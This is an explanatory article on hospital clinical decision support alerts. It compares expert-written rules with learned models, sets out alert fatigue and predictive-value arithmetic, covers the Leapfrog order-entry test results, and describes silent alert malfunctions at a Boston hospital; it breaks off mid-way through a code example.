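# Rule-based and data-driven clinical alerts in hospitals: coverage, upkeep and alert fatigue

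## How hospital alerts work and how their value is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives staff patient-specific advice or warnings during care. In a hospital, most of it runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the computer record of a patient's tests, drugs, notes and orders. Its most familiar form is the alert, a message that two drugs interact, that a dose is too high, or that a patient on the ward is getting worse. Most alerts are rule-based, meaning that they fire when a patient's data meet conditions written by experts. Learned alerts are newer and come from statistical models fitted to the records of past patients.

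Rule-based and data-driven alerts can both miss problems, and both can fire so often that staff stop reading them. Both also need upkeep because drugs, laboratory tests and record systems change. Whether hospitals should add data-driven alerts to their existing rules therefore depends on what each type misses, how much upkeep each needs, and how each affects staff's attention to alerts.

### One order, from entry to response

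Suppose a physician orders digoxin for a patient with heart failure. She uses the order entry system, the part of the EHR where clinicians order drugs and tests and where most drug alerts appear. *Beyond the threshold*, a paper on turning clinical guidelines into software, divides what happens next into standard parts. A trigger, in this case the order, starts the check. The software gathers input data from the record, such as the patient's other drugs, allergies and latest laboratory results. Rules or a statistical algorithm process the data, and any output is an intervention, such as a message on the screen. Rule-based and learned alerts can share every part except the processing.

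What the physician sees next depends on the hospital. At the 1,995-bed University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the order entry system checked prescriptions for drug and food interactions, pregnancy and breastfeeding, allergies, maximum doses and duplicate therapy, according to *Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness" (CMA)*. It graded drug interactions by severity on three levels, and physicians had to override the alert and give a reason only for the most severe. Intensive care used separate prescribing software with no built-in decision support, so the same digoxin order would have gone through unchecked there.

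An interruptive alert stops the user's work until she responds. A hard stop is an interruptive alert that also blocks the order and that she cannot simply dismiss. If the alert is not a hard stop, she can change the order, cancel it, or override the alert by continuing despite it.

Signing the order is only one possible trigger. If the patient's potassium is normal on Monday, when the physician orders the digoxin, and falls on Wednesday, a rule that runs only at order entry will miss the fall. HELP, the hospital information system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, avoided this problem by running its rules whenever new data arrived and also at set times (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999, *The HELP Hospital Information System*). A potassium result of 6.2, which is dangerously high, triggered a message to the nurse's pager even if no one was placing an order. A learned model can run at the same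 points, scoring the order at signing or rescoring the whole record every morning.

### The same order under a rule and under a learned model

Low potassium makes digitalis more toxic, and LDS Hospital had a rule for that by 1976. Hulse, Clark and colleagues (1976), in *Computerized Medication Monitoring System*, printed its logic, which in plain words runs:

- IF the patient is now receiving a digitalis drug
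- AND is not receiving a potassium supplement
- AND the latest serum potassium is below 3.4 mEq/L
- THEN suggest a supplement, and warn of digitalis toxicity.

Pharmacologists, pharmacists and physicians decided everything in the rule, including the figure of 3.4, by reading the literature, adding their own experience and agreeing on the criteria. Other rules in the set needed finer detail. The rule for aminoglycosides, antibiotics such as gentamicin that can damage the kidneys, fired only if the order was at least ten hours old and the record held no kidney test or drug level from the last three days. Another covered the cancer drug mercaptopurine given together with allopurinol, which calls for a lower dose of mercaptopurine. That rule calculated the dose per kilogram and did not fire if the physician had already reduced it. Hospitals did not always keep up this standard. More than forty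 years later, *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) still listed alerts that appear after the physician has taken the corrective step as a known flaw of such systems, along with pregnancy warnings for male patients.

A learned alert starts from stored records. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, cut each past hospital stay into 24-hour steps. At each step they summarised the patient's state as a list of numbers: the last value of a laboratory test, its change since the one before, whether a drug was active, how long ago a procedure took place. They then noted which drugs and tests the patient got over the following day. A model fitted to many such pairs estimates the probability of an action given a patient's state, and the score of a new action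 is

score = 1 − P(action | patient state).

In outline, then, and with an invented threshold:

- FROM past records, estimate how often patients in a state like this one received digitalis
- SCORE the present order as 1 minus that probability
- IF the score is above the threshold, say 0.95
- THEN warn that the order is unusual for such a patient.

If the estimate is 3%, the score is 0.97 and the alert fires. Fitting the model captures the link between potassium and digitalis if the pattern is in the records, so nobody has to write it down. The same procedure produces a model for each drug and each test, including the many for which no committee has written a rule. This is the main attraction, because rules take experts a long time to write and, as Hauskrecht and colleagues note, cover only a small part of the possible errors.

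A rule-based alert can name a danger and a remedy, while a data-driven score can show only that an order is rare. Hauskrecht and colleagues accept that a rare action is often not a mistake. Common mistakes can also go undetected. If staff on a ward habitually forget potassium supplements, leaving them out will score as normal care. People must still choose the score that triggers an alert, and this choice affects the number of alerts, as is clear from sepsis and deterioration scores.

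Other learned alerts score the patient's condition and need no order. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes one in live use in a children's intensive care unit, where a model with 550 variables predicts critical deterioration up to a day ahead.

### Origins, and what the early systems achieved

The first reminders were on paper. At the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, Clement McDonald wrote 390 protocols into the medical record system of a general medicine clinic. Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, describes the output as a printed report and a preprinted form for the visit, with suggestions to gather a finding, order a test or change a treatment. For example, if the patient was taking a diuretic, the system prompted the physician to check the serum potassium.

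In *Protocol-based computer reminders*, McDonald (1976) reported a trial in which two groups, nine physicians in all, each worked for a time with computer reminders and for a time without. The physicians responded to 51% of 327 events with the reminders and 22% of 385 events without them, and their level of experience made no difference. McDonald concluded that the physicians knew what to do but overlooked it, which is why a simple reminder could work without providing expertise. In a larger trial, reported in *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record*, McDonald, Hui and colleagues (1984) randomly assigned clinic physicians to work with or without reminders from 1,490 rules for two years. Physicians with reminders acted on 49% of indications, compared with 29% for those without. Both trials took place in outpatient clinics and measured what physicians did rather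 than what happened to their patients.

HELP grew out of an incident in which a computer warned of a problem but gave the nurse nothing she could interpret. In the unit for patients recovering from open-heart surgery at LDS Hospital, a row of lights above the nurses' display showed the state of each bed: green while the computer was sampling, yellow for an abnormal trend and red for an emergency. Gardner and colleagues recall that Homer Warner, a co-author, came in one day to find a yellow light on and a nurse taking the patient's blood pressure with a cuff, although a catheter in the other arm was already recording it. Warner and the surgeons went through the data, found a cardiac tamponade (blood pressing on the heart) and took the patient back to the operating room. The aim of HELP was to have the computer recognise such a pattern the next time.

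By 1976 the system held 149 drug rules. Over 16 months it checked 88,505 orders for 13,727 patients and produced 690 warnings, fewer than one per hundred orders. Physicians changed the treatment after 77% of them. These figures are remarkable compared with later ones, but the warnings went to a pharmacist rather than straight to physicians. The pharmacist could look at the chart and then phone the physician or leave a note, and Hulse and colleagues gave this arrangement much of the credit. The rules could also use laboratory results, which helped. Earlier programs at Stanford and in Los Angeles had done little more than compare pairs of drugs. At LDS Hospital, the rules that combined drugs with laboratory data made up a fifth of the total and produced 45% of the warnings, while nine rules on drugs and diseases never produced a warning.

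In one case from the paper, a computer warning led a physician to change a patient's treatment. The patient had started gentamicin without a check of kidney function. The computer suggested a serum creatinine test, and the result was 10.6 mg per 100 ml, a sign of severe kidney failure.

Later work at LDS Hospital came closer to measuring patients' outcomes. A reminder to give antibiotics before surgery raised the share of suitable patients who got them from 40% to 58%, and over the same period wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. Because this compares one period with another, other changes in the hospital may account for part of the fall in infections. Gardner and colleagues also describe using HELP to detect adverse drug events. Staff reported nine events by the usual manual methods in a period when the computer led to 731 verified ones.

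Few hospitals could build anything like this. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the systems of the 1970s as poorly integrated, slow to use and often confined to academic projects. Purchased rules spread instead. Companies such as First DataBank sell databases of drug knowledge, which a hospital connects to its order entry system and edits to suit its needs. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that Partners HealthCare in Boston had about 5,000 active interaction rules, drawn from commercial sources and approved by a local committee. By comparison, LDS Hospital had 52 interaction rules in 1976.

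Early tests of order entry as a whole were promising. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), from an American organisation that rates hospitals on safety, cites a study led by David Bates at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which medication errors fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. It is hard to say how much of that drop came from alerts, because the same system also gave physicians structured orders. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributes such gains to standard doses and legible orders as well as decision support, and rates alerts themselves as modestly effective at best. Later evidence on reminders shows smaller improvements than the first trials did. A Cochrane review, summarised in *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*, found a median improvement of 4.2%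 in how often clinicians followed the recommended step, whereas McDonald's first trial had found a gap of 29 percentage points. A likely reason, though nobody has isolated it, is that the pioneers wrote a few hundred rules for their own colleagues and monitored those rules closely.

### Sensitivity, predictive value and the base rate

Five measures recur in studies of alerts.

| Measure | Definition |
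|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | The share of real events for which an alert fires |
| Specificity | The share of cases without an event in which no alert fires |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that correspond to a real event |
| Override rate | The share of alerts after which the user continues with the order anyway |
| Alert burden | The number of alerts staff receive per order, per patient-day or per shift |

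An override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong, since a hurried physician may dismiss a correct warning. A cautious physician may also follow a pointless one. The 77% at LDS Hospital is therefore an acceptance rate, not a positive predictive value.

Positive predictive value is the measure that staff feel most directly, and it depends heavily on how rare the event is. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the rate of physiological deterioration among hospital patients at 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, 1,000 patient-days would include 20 events. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would fire for 16 of them, but it would also fire on 10% of the other 980 days, producing 98 false alerts. Of the 114 alerts, 16 would be true, which is a positive predictive value of 14%.

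| Per 1,000 patient-days, 20 events | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Events with an alert | 16 | 16 |
| Events missed | 4 | 4 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 62% |

With *p* for the share of days that have an event, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

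When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every event would raise the predictive value only from 14% to 17%, whereas raising specificity to 99% would raise it to 62%. Predictive value also depends on the population. On a unit where 10% of patient-days have an event, the original alert, unchanged, would have a predictive value of 47%.

The usual summary statistics are also less useful when events are rare. The alert in the left-hand column is right on about 90% of patient-days, but a system that never fired would be right on 98%. The C-statistic, which studies of learned alerts nearly always report, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with an event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Because it compares one case of each kind, it doesn't depend on how rare events are. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that this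 makes it useless to a hospital deciding whether to switch a score on.

The P-WIN model detected 73% of 99 critical deteriorations, compared with 39% for the unit's existing warning tool. Its positive predictive value was 12% per admission and 4% per alert. Both figures are correct, and they differ because one child can set off many alerts. The per-alert figure is the relevant one for a nurse who answers every alert.

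Alert burden is just as hard to measure. PSNet cites a study of 66 intensive-care beds whose monitors produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, and gives this as 187 per patient per day. But 2 million alerts over 66 beds come to nearly 1,000 per bed per day, so the 187 must refer to something narrower, presumably the alarms that made a sound. A plain count also gives a line of text at the edge of the screen the same weight as a box that halts an order, a weakness that *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert* points out. A more useful measure is the number of extra alarms for each additional event detected. On a 24-bed geriatric ward, *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* found that adding a second trigger to its score would, every ten days, catch one more event and produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

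Alert burden matters because too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts, including useful ones. Researchers do not agree on how to measure alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews. Twelve of those reviews reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only six reported sensitivity. Sensitivity is harder to measure because hospital logs record firings and overrides but not dangerous orders that set off no alert. To find those gaps, someone has to enter orders already known to be dangerous and check which ones set off no alert.

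## The national test of which dangerous orders hospital systems catch

In 2024, nearly 3,000 American hospitals tested which dangerous orders their own systems catch, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026). They used the CPOE (computerized physician order entry) Evaluation Tool, a simulation designed by researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah. Leapfrog Group has run it as part of its hospital survey since 2008. The results are the main evidence on coverage, the share of dangerous errors for which a system has any working check.

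### How a hospital takes the test

The procedure in Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) has two timed halves of three hours each. In the first, staff download between 9 and 13 invented patients and admit them to the hospital's live record system, or to a copy that matches it exactly. Each patient has an age, a weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. In the second half, a prescriber enters and signs a list of drug orders for these patients, records any advice that appears, and cancels each order before entering the next. Signing is required because some systems run certain checks only at that point. The prescriber must be someone who regularly orders drugs at the hospital, so a pharmacist or a member of the computer staff can't enter the orders instead. If the hospital sets different levels of checking for different staff, the test must use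 the lowest.

The prescriber records both coloured flags beside the order and boxes that stop her work, but she leaves out messages that went only to the pharmacist and anything she would have had to click to see. A high score therefore shows that warnings appeared, but it doesn't measure whether a busy physician would have followed them.

Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, 2020). The test orders are confidential, but Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) gives examples of each type. The examples include prescribing a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a beta-blocker that can narrow the airways to a patient with asthma, or digoxin to a patient with low potassium, which is the danger that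 the LDS Hospital rule addressed.

The list also contains harmless control orders that should raise no alert. Without them, a hospital could score 100% by reporting a warning for every order. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on the control orders or that run out of time, and makes them wait 120 days before trying again. Leapfrog disqualifies less than 1% of hospitals a year, according to Classen and colleagues.

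For the years they studied, the score was

score = dangerous orders that raised the right warning / dangerous orders the hospital could enter.

The test excludes orders for drugs the hospital doesn't stock from both numbers. It still counts orders that call for a type of check the hospital lacks, so a hospital with no age alerts scores zero on the age orders.

### Scores from 2009 to 2018

Classen and colleagues analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals. They divided the checks into basic and advanced. Basic checks cover allergies, the route by which a drug is given, single doses, drug interactions and duplicate therapy. Advanced checks cover daily doses and the patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results, and they prompt for the follow-up tests some drugs require.

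| Mean score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug-allergy | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug-diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Scores on basic and advanced checks both rose by about 16 percentage points. Classen and colleagues write that basic checks improved far more, but the difference is in the proportional drop in missed orders. Hospitals halved their misses on basic orders while cutting those on advanced orders by only about a quarter, and in 2018 they still missed more than half of the advanced orders.

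The group of hospitals behind these averages changed over time, growing from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018. Because the survey is voluntary, hospitals with an interest in safety are probably over-represented. Progress was also uneven. Among 1,183 hospitals in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the mean score rose from 59.3% in 2017 to 66.5% in 2018, a large gain for one year. Some of that gain may come from hospitals getting used to a new version of the test, since the developers had updated its content in 2017.

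*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest breakdown by category, from a smaller sample of 112 hospitals that took the test in 2017 or 2018. Their mean overall score was 67.3%, close to the national figure.

| Type of check | Orders caught | What the software compares the order with |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 98.1% | Allergy list |
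| Route | 94.0% | Permitted routes |
| Single dose | 88.2% | Dose limits |
| Daily dose | 87.7% | Dose limits |
| Drug interaction | 77.5% | Other current drugs |
| Duplicate therapy | 70.4% | Other current drugs |
| Laboratory | 52.4% | Test results |
| Monitoring | 32.6% | Follow-up tests the drug requires |
| Diagnosis | 32.4% | Recorded diagnoses |
| Age | 31.4% | Patient's age |

Dose checks raise the advanced average considerably; the other four advanced categories average 37%. A hospital of this period would nearly always catch a penicillin order for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, but had only about an even chance of catching the digoxin order for the patient with low potassium.

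Higher scores seem to go with less harm. Leung and colleagues (2013), whose work the national study cites, found 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% rise in the score. This relationship is suspiciously steep, because if it held throughout, a hospital that gained 15 points would prevent 12 injuries per 100 admissions. The relationship probably also reflects other differences between careful and careless hospitals.

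### Fatal orders, nuisance orders and noise

Two groups of test orders help show whether a hospital can catch more errors without more unnecessary alerts. Fatal orders reproduce errors that have killed patients, preferably several. Nuisance orders are drug combinations that should not set off an alert, such as pairs that physicians once thought dangerous but later proved safe. Bates, Newark and colleagues (2019) compared hospitals on both groups in *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records*, the final report of the team that develops the test. Zoe Co, a member of the team, led its 2020 paper on the same question, *The Tradeoffs Between Safety and Alert Fatigue*.

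The fatal orders were of a kind that had already killed someone. Hospitals' systems gave warnings for 75.7% of them in 2017 and 83% in 2018. The team had expected all hospitals to catch all of them.

The evidence on unnecessary alerts is mixed. Hospitals that wrongly alerted on more than one nuisance order had overall scores 3.19% higher than the rest. Bates and colleagues conclude that some hospitals may achieve their high scores by alerting too often, with severity thresholds set so low that every alert fires. At the time, nuisance orders did not count towards the overall score, so alerting on them did not lower it.

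But hospitals improved on both counts between 2014 and 2018. The mean overall score rose from 58.7% to 65.6%, and the share of nuisance orders that correctly triggered no alert rose from 65.7% to 89.7%. A 3% advantage is also small when 2018 scores ranged from about 14% to 100%. Over-alerting may help explain why one good hospital scores slightly higher than another, but it can't account for a range that wide. The nuisance orders don't measure total alert burden, because they are only a handful of known pairs. A system that stays silent on all of them may still interrupt physicians all day over other orders.

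### The standard that 90% of hospitals meet

TechTarget's *Leapfrog* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for order entry in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. TechTarget describes this as adoption of the technology, but Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* (2024) explains that most hospitals already have such systems and that the figure counts those whose systems pass. Becker's gives 88% for 2024 and 65.6% for 2018. The mean test score in 2018 was also 65.6%, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

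To meet the standard, a hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders by computer and handle at least 60% of the test orders correctly. On a test of 50 orders, the number Leapfrog Group (2010) used for adult hospitals in its first round, a hospital could get 20 wrong and still pass. Health Data Management's *CPOE use nearly universal, but hospitals at risk for drug errors* describes an earlier, lower standard, which required hospitals to catch 50% of test errors and enter 75% of orders by computer. Two-thirds of surveyed hospitals met that standard, and more hospitals now meet the higher one.

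How much of it lies in the weak categories is unclear, because Leapfrog publishes only a combined rating for each hospital and gives the category scores only to the hospital itself. The test has also changed. In 2021 Leapfrog merged the interaction and duplication orders into one category, according to Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for adult and general hospitals* (2021). The current version no longer has a separate allergy category, which used to be the easiest, but it has one for excessive alerts. Leapfrog bases the overall score on orders "across all categories", according to Leapfrog Group's *The Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026), so hospitals now appear to earn credit for not alerting on low-priority combinations.

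By a rough calculation, the average hospital of 2017–2018 would score about 62% and pass, while missing two-thirds of the diagnosis, age and monitoring orders. The calculation uses the category scores above, leaves out allergy, merges categories as Leapfrog has done, and adds a score of 89.7% for not alerting on nuisance orders. It assumes that the eight resulting categories carry equal weight.

### Why coverage thins out

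Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a hospital stocks 400 drugs, the number of possible pairs is

400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800.

If the danger also depends on which of 50 diagnoses the patient has, there are

79,800 × 50 = 3,990,000

combinations, or about 4 million. Dividing kidney function into three grades brings the total to about 12 million. Nobody needs a rule for each, because most combinations are harmless and one rule can cover a whole class of drugs. But experts still have to work out which ones matter, and the more specific a combination is, the fewer patients anyone has studied. Long lists of rules are no guarantee of coverage either: in one intensive-care rule set, few of the rules ever fired.

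But the number of combinations doesn't fully explain the scores. Checking 400 drugs against 50 diagnoses involves 20,000 combinations, about a quarter of the number of drug pairs, yet hospitals caught only 32% of the orders that conflicted with a diagnosis, compared with 78% of the drug interactions. Age checks are simpler still, needing at most a few hundred limits and the patient's age, which is in every record, but hospitals caught only 31% of the orders that were unsafe for the patient's age.

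Missing data are a serious problem on real wards. An asthma rule can use a coded entry in the patient's diagnosis list, but it will miss asthma that a physician mentioned only in a typed note, and a kidney rule cannot work until someone has ordered a creatinine test. In the Leapfrog test, though, staff enter every diagnosis and laboratory result before they start. Missing data therefore cannot explain the low scores, and coverage of real patients is presumably worse.

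The remaining explanations are the rules themselves and how hospitals set them up. Some hospitals may have switched off age and diagnosis checks on purpose to avoid frequent alerts. Leapfrog's example of an age error is diazepam for a patient over 65, and an alert for that would appear constantly on a ward full of older patients. This is a guess, because the test records only whether an alert appeared.

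Hospitals that buy their rules are also limited by what the product can do. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, discussed the problem with a panel that included five commercial suppliers of drug knowledge. The suppliers' lists of important interactions overlapped little. Suppliers knew that age and laboratory values change the danger of a drug combination, but they couldn't easily include these factors in their rules because each hospital's record stores the values in its own way, which the supplier can't control. A hospital can adapt the list itself, but may then have to review its changes every time the supplier sends an update.

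Purchased interaction alerts check for drugs that a patient is taking together, so they can't warn about the danger of stopping one. For example, if a patient takes both clonidine and propranolol and a physician stops the clonidine, the patient's blood pressure can rise.

### A change of supplier in Seoul

Samsung Medical Center, a 1,975-bed hospital in Seoul, replaced its purchased drug knowledge base in May 2019. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared alerts in the hospital's emergency department before and after the change. The new product cost less and was updated weekly instead of monthly, but it had no drug-diagnosis or duplicate-therapy alerts. The old product had drug-diagnosis alerts for 5,208 drugs and duplicate-therapy alerts for 467. The number of covered drugs, summed across all alert types, fell from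 113,340 to 42,656.

One might expect fewer alerts from a smaller set of rules. Instead, the number of alerts per 100 orders rose from 12.6 to 14.1, and physicians overrode 67.4% of them, compared with 60.8% before. Both products covered most of the drugs that the department commonly used, so the loss of breadth had little effect on the daily count. What changed was the detail of individual rules:

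| Drug | Orders with an alert, before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketorolac 30 mg (painkiller) | 62.2% | 8.3% | The old product set the maximum single dose at 15 mg |
| Sodium bicarbonate 8.4%, 20 mL | 0.1% | 57.5% | The new product set a dose limit far below what emergency physicians give for severe acidosis |
| Propacetamol 1 g (painkiller) | 26.7% | 62.4% | The old product warned about pregnancy, the new one about use in children |

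The hospital learned this from its own logs after the switch. It could not have known beforehand because, as Jung and colleagues note, the suppliers do not disclose the rules that trigger alerts. The comparison is limited because the second period overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, the hospital changed some dose limits during the study, and nobody checked whether more patients were harmed. Still, it shows that coverage and noise can get worse together, and that a hospital can lose a whole class of checks through a purchasing decision.

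### Same software, different scores

Hospitals with the same products score very differently, so purchased rules are not the main constraint. Bates and colleagues looked at the four most common combinations of record system and drug database in 2018. In one combination, hospitals' scores ranged from 13.9% to 100%. Even in the most uniform one, the highest and lowest scores were 65 points apart. Classen and colleagues found that the choice of record system explained 9.9% of the variation in scores, and that adding hospital size, location, ownership and similar traits raised this only to 14.6%.

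Several hospitals had perfect scores in every category, and together they used systems from all nine vendor groups in the study. This is the best evidence that much of the gap comes from local set-up rather than an inherent limit of rules. A hospital at 14% can probably gain more from switching on and adjusting checks its software already supports than from adding a statistical model. The case is different for a hospital near the top, because a perfect score covers a few dozen well-known errors. The test can't show how the hospital's system would handle a dangerous combination that no expert thought to include.

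The test also covers only drug orders in adult care. Leapfrog rates children's hospitals on the share of orders they enter by computer, but does not test what the computer catches. Because hospitals take the test about once a year, it can miss an alert that breaks between tests, as one did in Boston. Apart from the monitoring prompts, every test order concerns something the prescriber did, so the test does not cover treatments that nobody ordered or patients who are slowly getting worse. Bates and colleagues tried to extend the test to unnecessary laboratory tests and procedures. When they piloted the new orders at three hospitals, none of the systems stopped any of them.

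## An alert that silently stopped working in Boston, and what rules cost to maintain

A hospital can also lose a check it already has. In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital, was demonstrating the hospital's outpatient record system and wanted to show its reminder about amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that commonly makes the thyroid underactive. The reminder should have appeared for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. Wright tried several test patients who fitted that description, but nothing appeared.

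### Why nobody noticed for three years

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to a single number. In outline, the rule ran:

- IF the patient's drug list contains code 40 (amiodarone)
- AND the patient has taken the drug for at least a year
- AND the record holds no thyroid test from the past year
- THEN suggest a thyroid test.

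In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone had changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody had updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued. Only patients who started amiodarone after the change had the new code, and they were not due a reminder in their first year anyway. The fault therefore had no visible effect for twelve months. After that, the number of reminders gradually fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and were replaced by patients with the new one.

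Wright and colleagues estimated the loss by fitting a trend line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quiet weekends. The line predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients who went without a reminder is smaller, because the same reminder can appear several times for one person. The estimate doesn't show how many patients missed a test or were harmed.

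### Three more failures at the same hospital

The discovery prompted the team to plot daily counts for all 201 active alerts and look for unusual patterns. They eventually documented four malfunctions.

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
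| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 surplus alerts |
| Antiplatelet drug for coronary disease | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 surplus alerts |

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, but the reminder to test two-year-olds abruptly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed only in 2011. The log in which staff recorded rule changes by hand had no entry for this rule after 2006. A bug had made the automatic log useless for reconstructing the order of events, so the team restored old backup tapes and compared versions of the rule from before and after the problem began. Someone had added two conditions, one on gender and one on smoking status, without filling in any values.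 The system treated a condition with no value as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule. If so, testing would have covered only the rule that the engineer meant to change.

The upgrade failure was much easier to notice. A programmer had added a command to stop variable names from clashing, which should have had no other effect. Instead, the system suggested mammograms, Pap smears and several medicines for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the antiplatelet case, the rule relied on a separate service to list drugs such as aspirin. After a server restart, the service returned an empty list, so every patient with coronary disease appeared untreated.

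The two faults that stopped an alert from firing lasted years, while those that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks. Users complain about wrong alerts, but a physician has little reason to notice when a reminder she wasn't expecting doesn't appear.

### How common malfunctions are, and where they come from

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who answered, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, while routine testing had found them at nine. No officer was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. Officers with a malfunction to describe had more reason to answer,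 so the 93% is not a national rate. However, they could report only faults that somebody had found, so the survey may also have missed some malfunctions.

Alerts also malfunctioned in commercial record systems, not only in Boston's home-made software. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) used interviews, an online form and searches of alert logs to gather a larger set of 68 cases from 14 American sites, most of which ran commercial systems.

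| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design, built wrongly | 14 | A rule for inhaled fluticasone also fires for the nasal spray |
| Faulty design | 11 | A rule for all heparins omits the low-molecular-weight ones |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | A new brand of a drug is missing from the rule's list |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
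| Move between computer environments | 7 | An untested rule goes live along with a tested batch |
| New kind of value | 6 | Weights switch from pounds to kilograms |
| Other | 10 | An outside service fails; a rule stays switched off |

In 37 of the 68 cases the alert had never worked properly, and in the other 31 it broke later. In 33 cases the alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Users reported more than half of the cases, and they seldom report missing alerts, so the true share of silent failures is probably higher. One hospital's flu-vaccine reminder failed to appear in two separate years because the employee who switched it on each season was on leave.

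In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine further faults, all involving the codes for how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body.

Hospitals can watch for sudden changes in alert counts. At one site in the 2018 collection, an outside service that checked imaging orders stopped returning results for four days. No user complained, but automatic monitoring caught the fall from more than 1,000 alerts a day to none. The slow decline of the amiodarone reminder would have been harder to catch this way. For gradual declines, checking the data that feed a rule should work better. At another site, an analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. Physicians had switched to a new brand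 that was missing from the rule for monitoring the drug. The same check in Boston could have shown within weeks that code 40 had vanished from new prescriptions.

### The work behind a rule

Experts have to agree on what a rule should do before anyone writes it. For the kidney-dosing advice in the Boston record system, a nephrologist, a pharmacist and a general internist reviewed every drug on the hospital's list, according to *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Ready-made tables of limits save only part of this work. In *OntoPharma*, Calvo-Cidoncha, Camacho-Hernando and colleagues (2022) built dose, interaction, kidney and allergy alerts at a 710-bed hospital in Barcelona from existing Spanish and Catalan data sets and a local table of antibiotic doses. They still had to leave out many maximum doses. For example, the daily limit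 for oral amoxicillin is 6,000 mg alone and 2,625 mg in combination with clavulanic acid, and their rules did not represent that difference. They also left out kidney doses for patients on dialysis and limits that depend on why the patient is taking the drug, as with aspirin. The project began in 2016, and the alerts went live on one 20-bed ward in July 2020. Physicians there accepted 48.7% of 823 alerts.

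The rule must then connect to the hospital's own data. The Arden Syntax, a standard language for medical rules, shows why this is hard. In a simplified form, the digitalis rule from LDS Hospital would look something like this:

```
potassium  := READ LAST {serum potassium};
digitalis  := READ LAST {active digitalis order};
supplement := READ LAST {active potassium supplement};
IF potassium < 3.4 AND digitalis IS PRESENT
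   AND supplement IS NOT PRESENT
THEN CONCLUDE TRUE;
```

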